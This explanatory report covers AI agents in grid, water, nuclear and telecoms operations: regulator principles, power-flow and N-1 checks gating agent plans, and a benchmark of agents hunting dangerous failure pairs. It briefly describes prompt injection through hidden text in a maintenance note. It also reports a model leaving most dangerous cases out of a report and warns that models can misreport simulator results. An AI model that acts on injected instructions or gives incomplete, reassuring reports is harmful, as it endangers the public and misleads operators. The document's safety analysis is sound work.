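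The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) describe the contents of *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) as principles, not requirements or guidance.

| | AI in operational technology (December 2025) | Agents in IT (May 2026) | AI in nuclear applications (September 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Voluntary advice | General advice | Principles only |
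| Testing | On test systems first, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in production | In isolated environments, including simulated attacks, before access grows in stages | Needed, but can't give significant assurance by itself |
| Human authority | Limited AI control of equipment without a person in the loop | Human approval before high-impact actions, with people deciding which actions those are | People need the knowledge, information and time to take over |
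| Fallback | Conventional automation or manual control when the AI falls below set thresholds | Stop and call a person when uncertain, and be able to restore an earlier version | Independent conventional systems that limit the AI or make up for its failure |

None of the three sets an error rate at which an AI system may act. The May advice does suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a person for high-risk ones. Approval by several agents adds little protection if they all use the same model.

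The nuclear regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. They are most concerned about systems whose failure would be serious and whose output people can't verify in time. But advice that seems to have little to do with safety can also affect it. In their example, an AI system analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which shut down the reactor more often and put needless demands on its safety systems.

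The regulators also write that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. Taken literally, this is too strong, because an operator can use tests to put an upper bound on an agent's error rate for similar incidents. But that bound doesn't apply to untested conditions, and a reactor's designers have to plan for accidents that have never happened. The regulators' main remedy is to have conventional systems restrict the AI's output. If every output within the permitted range is safe, the operator can rely on the restriction instead of the AI.

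The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the main body for electricity in North America, writes mandatory reliability standards, but its white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations imposes no duties. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, NERC notes in the paper that new AI products have multiplied while the grid has become more complex. Control-room decisions remain with NERC-certified operators, so a utility that installs an agent still needs a certified person to decide on the switching.

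### Agents in control rooms, networks and plants

The grid tools that laboratories and research institutes have described mostly advise operators. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, offers aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms and the network and writes summaries for the control room. An operator can check a summary against the original alarms. Anyone can try aLLarMa online, but that doesn't show that a control room depends on it.

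Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents SEA-IT, a similar alarm tool from a US national laboratory. It is meant to guide and support operators, and its model runs on the premises, so a utility could keep the same version for as long as it likes.

OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* introduces a 2026 panel on field experience at EPRI, a national laboratory, the operator of most of California's grid, and OATI itself, which sells software to energy companies. OATI warns that one wrong recommendation could cascade into an outage. This could happen even with a tool that only advises.

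Telecoms companies have more room to let software act. A mobile operator can apply a new setting to a few cells, compare the number of dropped calls before and after, and restore the old setting if calls get worse. A grid operator cannot try out a breaker change this way, because a breaker is either open or closed. Even so, the Accenture study placed most telecoms companies on the two lowest levels of autonomy.

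Nuclear plants are at an earlier stage. The CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote in 2024 that the industry had little experience of AI in safety and security applications and was mostly doing research. The SANS survey found that some AI systems in other industrial plants can already write to the control system. Staff don't always know whether theirs can, and they need to know this to check an agent's commands properly.

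### Checking a switching plan with a power-flow calculation

Engineers have a better way to check a proposed action in a power grid than in an online shop, because they know the physical laws that determine its effects. A *power-flow calculation* works out how much power each line will carry, given what power stations supply and customers use. In the simplest version, called DC power flow, the power on a line from point i to point j is

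flow = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

Here θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each end of the line, and x is the line's reactance, which measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. At every point in the grid, the power going in must equal the power coming out.

Suppose a power station at A supplies 150 megawatts (MW) to a city at C. One line runs directly from A to C. A second route uses two lines, one from A to a substation at B and one from B to C. All three lines have the same reactance, and each can carry 120 MW. The route through B has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries 50 MW while the direct line carries 100 MW.

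An agent proposes opening the breaker on the direct line so that a crew can repair it. The calculation shows that both lines through B would then carry 150 MW, 30 MW over their limit, so the software rejects the plan. At night, when the city needs only 90 MW, the same plan would keep every line within its limit.

The result depends only on the plan and the grid data. Five runs that reached the same plan by different routes would get the same verdict, whether the agent studied the network for ten minutes or guessed. An execution gateway works on the same principle, but this test is more informative than one a shop can run because the calculation predicts the plan's effect on the whole network.

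A proper check also covers what would happen if something else failed. Grid operators normally require the system to survive the loss of any single component, a rule they call *N-1*. With the direct line open at night, the city depends on the route through B, and losing either line on that route would cut it off. The night plan would therefore fail an N-1 check even though it passes a check of normal flows.

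For a water tank, the model can be even simpler. If a tank has a surface area of 200 square metres and takes in 50 cubic metres an hour, closing its outlet for two hours raises the water by half a metre. Software can reject the plan if the tank has only 40 centimetres to spare.

These calculations will predict the wrong flows if their data is wrong, for example if the grid model shows a breaker as closed when it is open. The model also has no information about the repair crew. If an agent proposed closing the breaker while the crew was still working, the proposal would pass the power-flow check because the flows would be acceptable. The utility needs a separate record of who is working where, and the gateway must block any command to energise a line until the crew has signed off.

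Research systems differ in how strictly they use such checks. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, distinguishes systems that pass on a simulator's output from those in which a failed check blocks the answer. It classes the check in one system, Grid-Agent, as partial and finds none in another, PowerGraph-LLM, where the language model predicts the power flows itself. The tutorial rates its own system above both, so the comparison isn't impartial, but the distinction is useful because a model can misreport a simulator's results, while a separate program that blocks failed plans doesn't rely on the model's report.

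The test networks are also small. *Grid-Agent* (2025) covers networks with 14 to 69 connection points and three to nine devices that the agent could control, while a large transmission grid has thousands of connection points.

### Agents searching for dangerous failures

A physical check can reject a bad plan, but somebody still has to decide what to check. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the pairs of line or transformer failures that would overload a grid most. The grid was a standard research model with 39 connection points and 46 lines and transformers that could fail, giving 1,035 possible pairs. The agent could run the power-flow calculation on only 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 worst.

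The team created eight versions of the grid, with different demand and generation, and compared four language models against simple scripts. A case counted as found only if the agent both calculated and reported it.

| Method | Pairs calculated | Share of the 20 worst found | Severity of the worst pair calculated, compared with the true worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script: most heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 52% | 100% |
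| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% | 96% |
| Script: mixture of three rankings | 80 | 23% | 100% |
| Script: estimated flows after the failure | 80 | 8% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% | 90% |
| Random choice | 80 | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R-35B | 19 | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 28 | 1% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 found six of the 20 worst pairs on average, and the best script found about ten. GPT-5.5 had that script's ranking among its tools, so it could have matched the result by calculating the top 80 pairs. Qwen3.5 seems to have done that with a different ranking, and its scores are identical to those of the corresponding script. Command-R calculated 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report for only one grid in eight.

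GPT-5.5's results also varied much more between versions of the grid than the best script's did, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points compared with 2. This spread comes from different versions of the grid, not repeated runs on one version, so it doesn't measure non-determinism.

The result shows that physical checks can miss what an agent leaves out of its report. GPT-5.5 supported every pair in its report with a calculation, so a program that verified the report would find no errors. But the report left out 14 of the 20 most dangerous pairs on average, and a control-room engineer who took it for a complete list would be falsely reassured. Mylonas and colleagues therefore also score agents on the dangerous cases they omit or report without evidence.

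None of the language models tried to reduce the danger, although they had a tool for adjusting the power stations' output. A script that used this tool lowered the overload score by 7.7%.

The simulator ignores voltage limits, limits on reactive power (the part of alternating current that supports voltage), the detailed operating limits of generators, and transformer controls. It models only the steady state, so it can't show whether generators would fall out of step in the seconds after a failure. The limit of 80 calculations is artificial for such a small grid, because a computer can check all 1,035 pairs of lines. It becomes realistic for a grid with 10,000 lines, which has about 50 million pairs.

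Newer models may search better. For now, the result supports advice from CISA and its partners to consider whether an established method meets the need before adopting a more complex AI-based one.

### The case for caution and the cost of refusal

In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. An AI failure at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but a failure in a utility's AI-enabled control system might cut off power or water.

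AI will probably replace staff gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. Infrastructure and AI also increasingly depend on each other, since data centres need power, water and telecoms. A utility that relied on a remote agent to restore power could therefore lose the agent in the same outage.

The argument about timing is convincing. A utility can easily refuse an agent write access while it still has experienced operators, but it can't quickly rehire them ten years later. The comparison with the internet fits an agent with write access better than a tool that reads exported data, because only the agent creates a new route into the control system, as an internet connection did. People can still come to depend on the tool, though.

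Industrial security specialists also warn of deliberate attacks. Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* reports a warning from the security company e2e-assure that attackers already exploit AI while the protection of operational technology lags behind official advice. When WaterISAC, the water industry's security centre, passed the December guidance on to utilities in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), it also warned that attackers increasingly target these systems.

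Agents are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a maintenance note. A power-flow check would still block a plan that overloaded a line, but it might not block one that cut off a hospital, because disconnecting a small customer may leave every other line within its limits.

But refusing such tools altogether also has drawbacks for utilities. Kroposki (2025) begins *Generative AI for Grid Operations* with the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when demand reached 69 gigawatts, above the extreme winter estimate of 67. He adds that ordinary weather can also set off many alarms, which operators have to sort through while the fault continues. OATI observes that today's grid operators manage more data and faster change, often with less experience than their predecessors had.

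These are better arguments for help with diagnosis than for write access. Suppose a local outage lasts 90 minutes, including 40 spent finding the fault and two spent approving the switching plan. An agent that halves diagnosis time saves 20 minutes without operating any equipment. Letting it act without approval saves at most two more. The case for write access could be stronger in a major storm, when hundreds of plans may wait for the same few operators, but mistakes are also more likely to spread then because the grid has less spare capacity.

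A shortage of experienced staff makes an agent more attractive and also leaves fewer people who can tell when it is wrong. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage or vibration readings, and to keep up their skills in running equipment by hand. Both take working hours, so a utility that installs an agent because it is short of staff has to set aside some of the time the agent saves for them.
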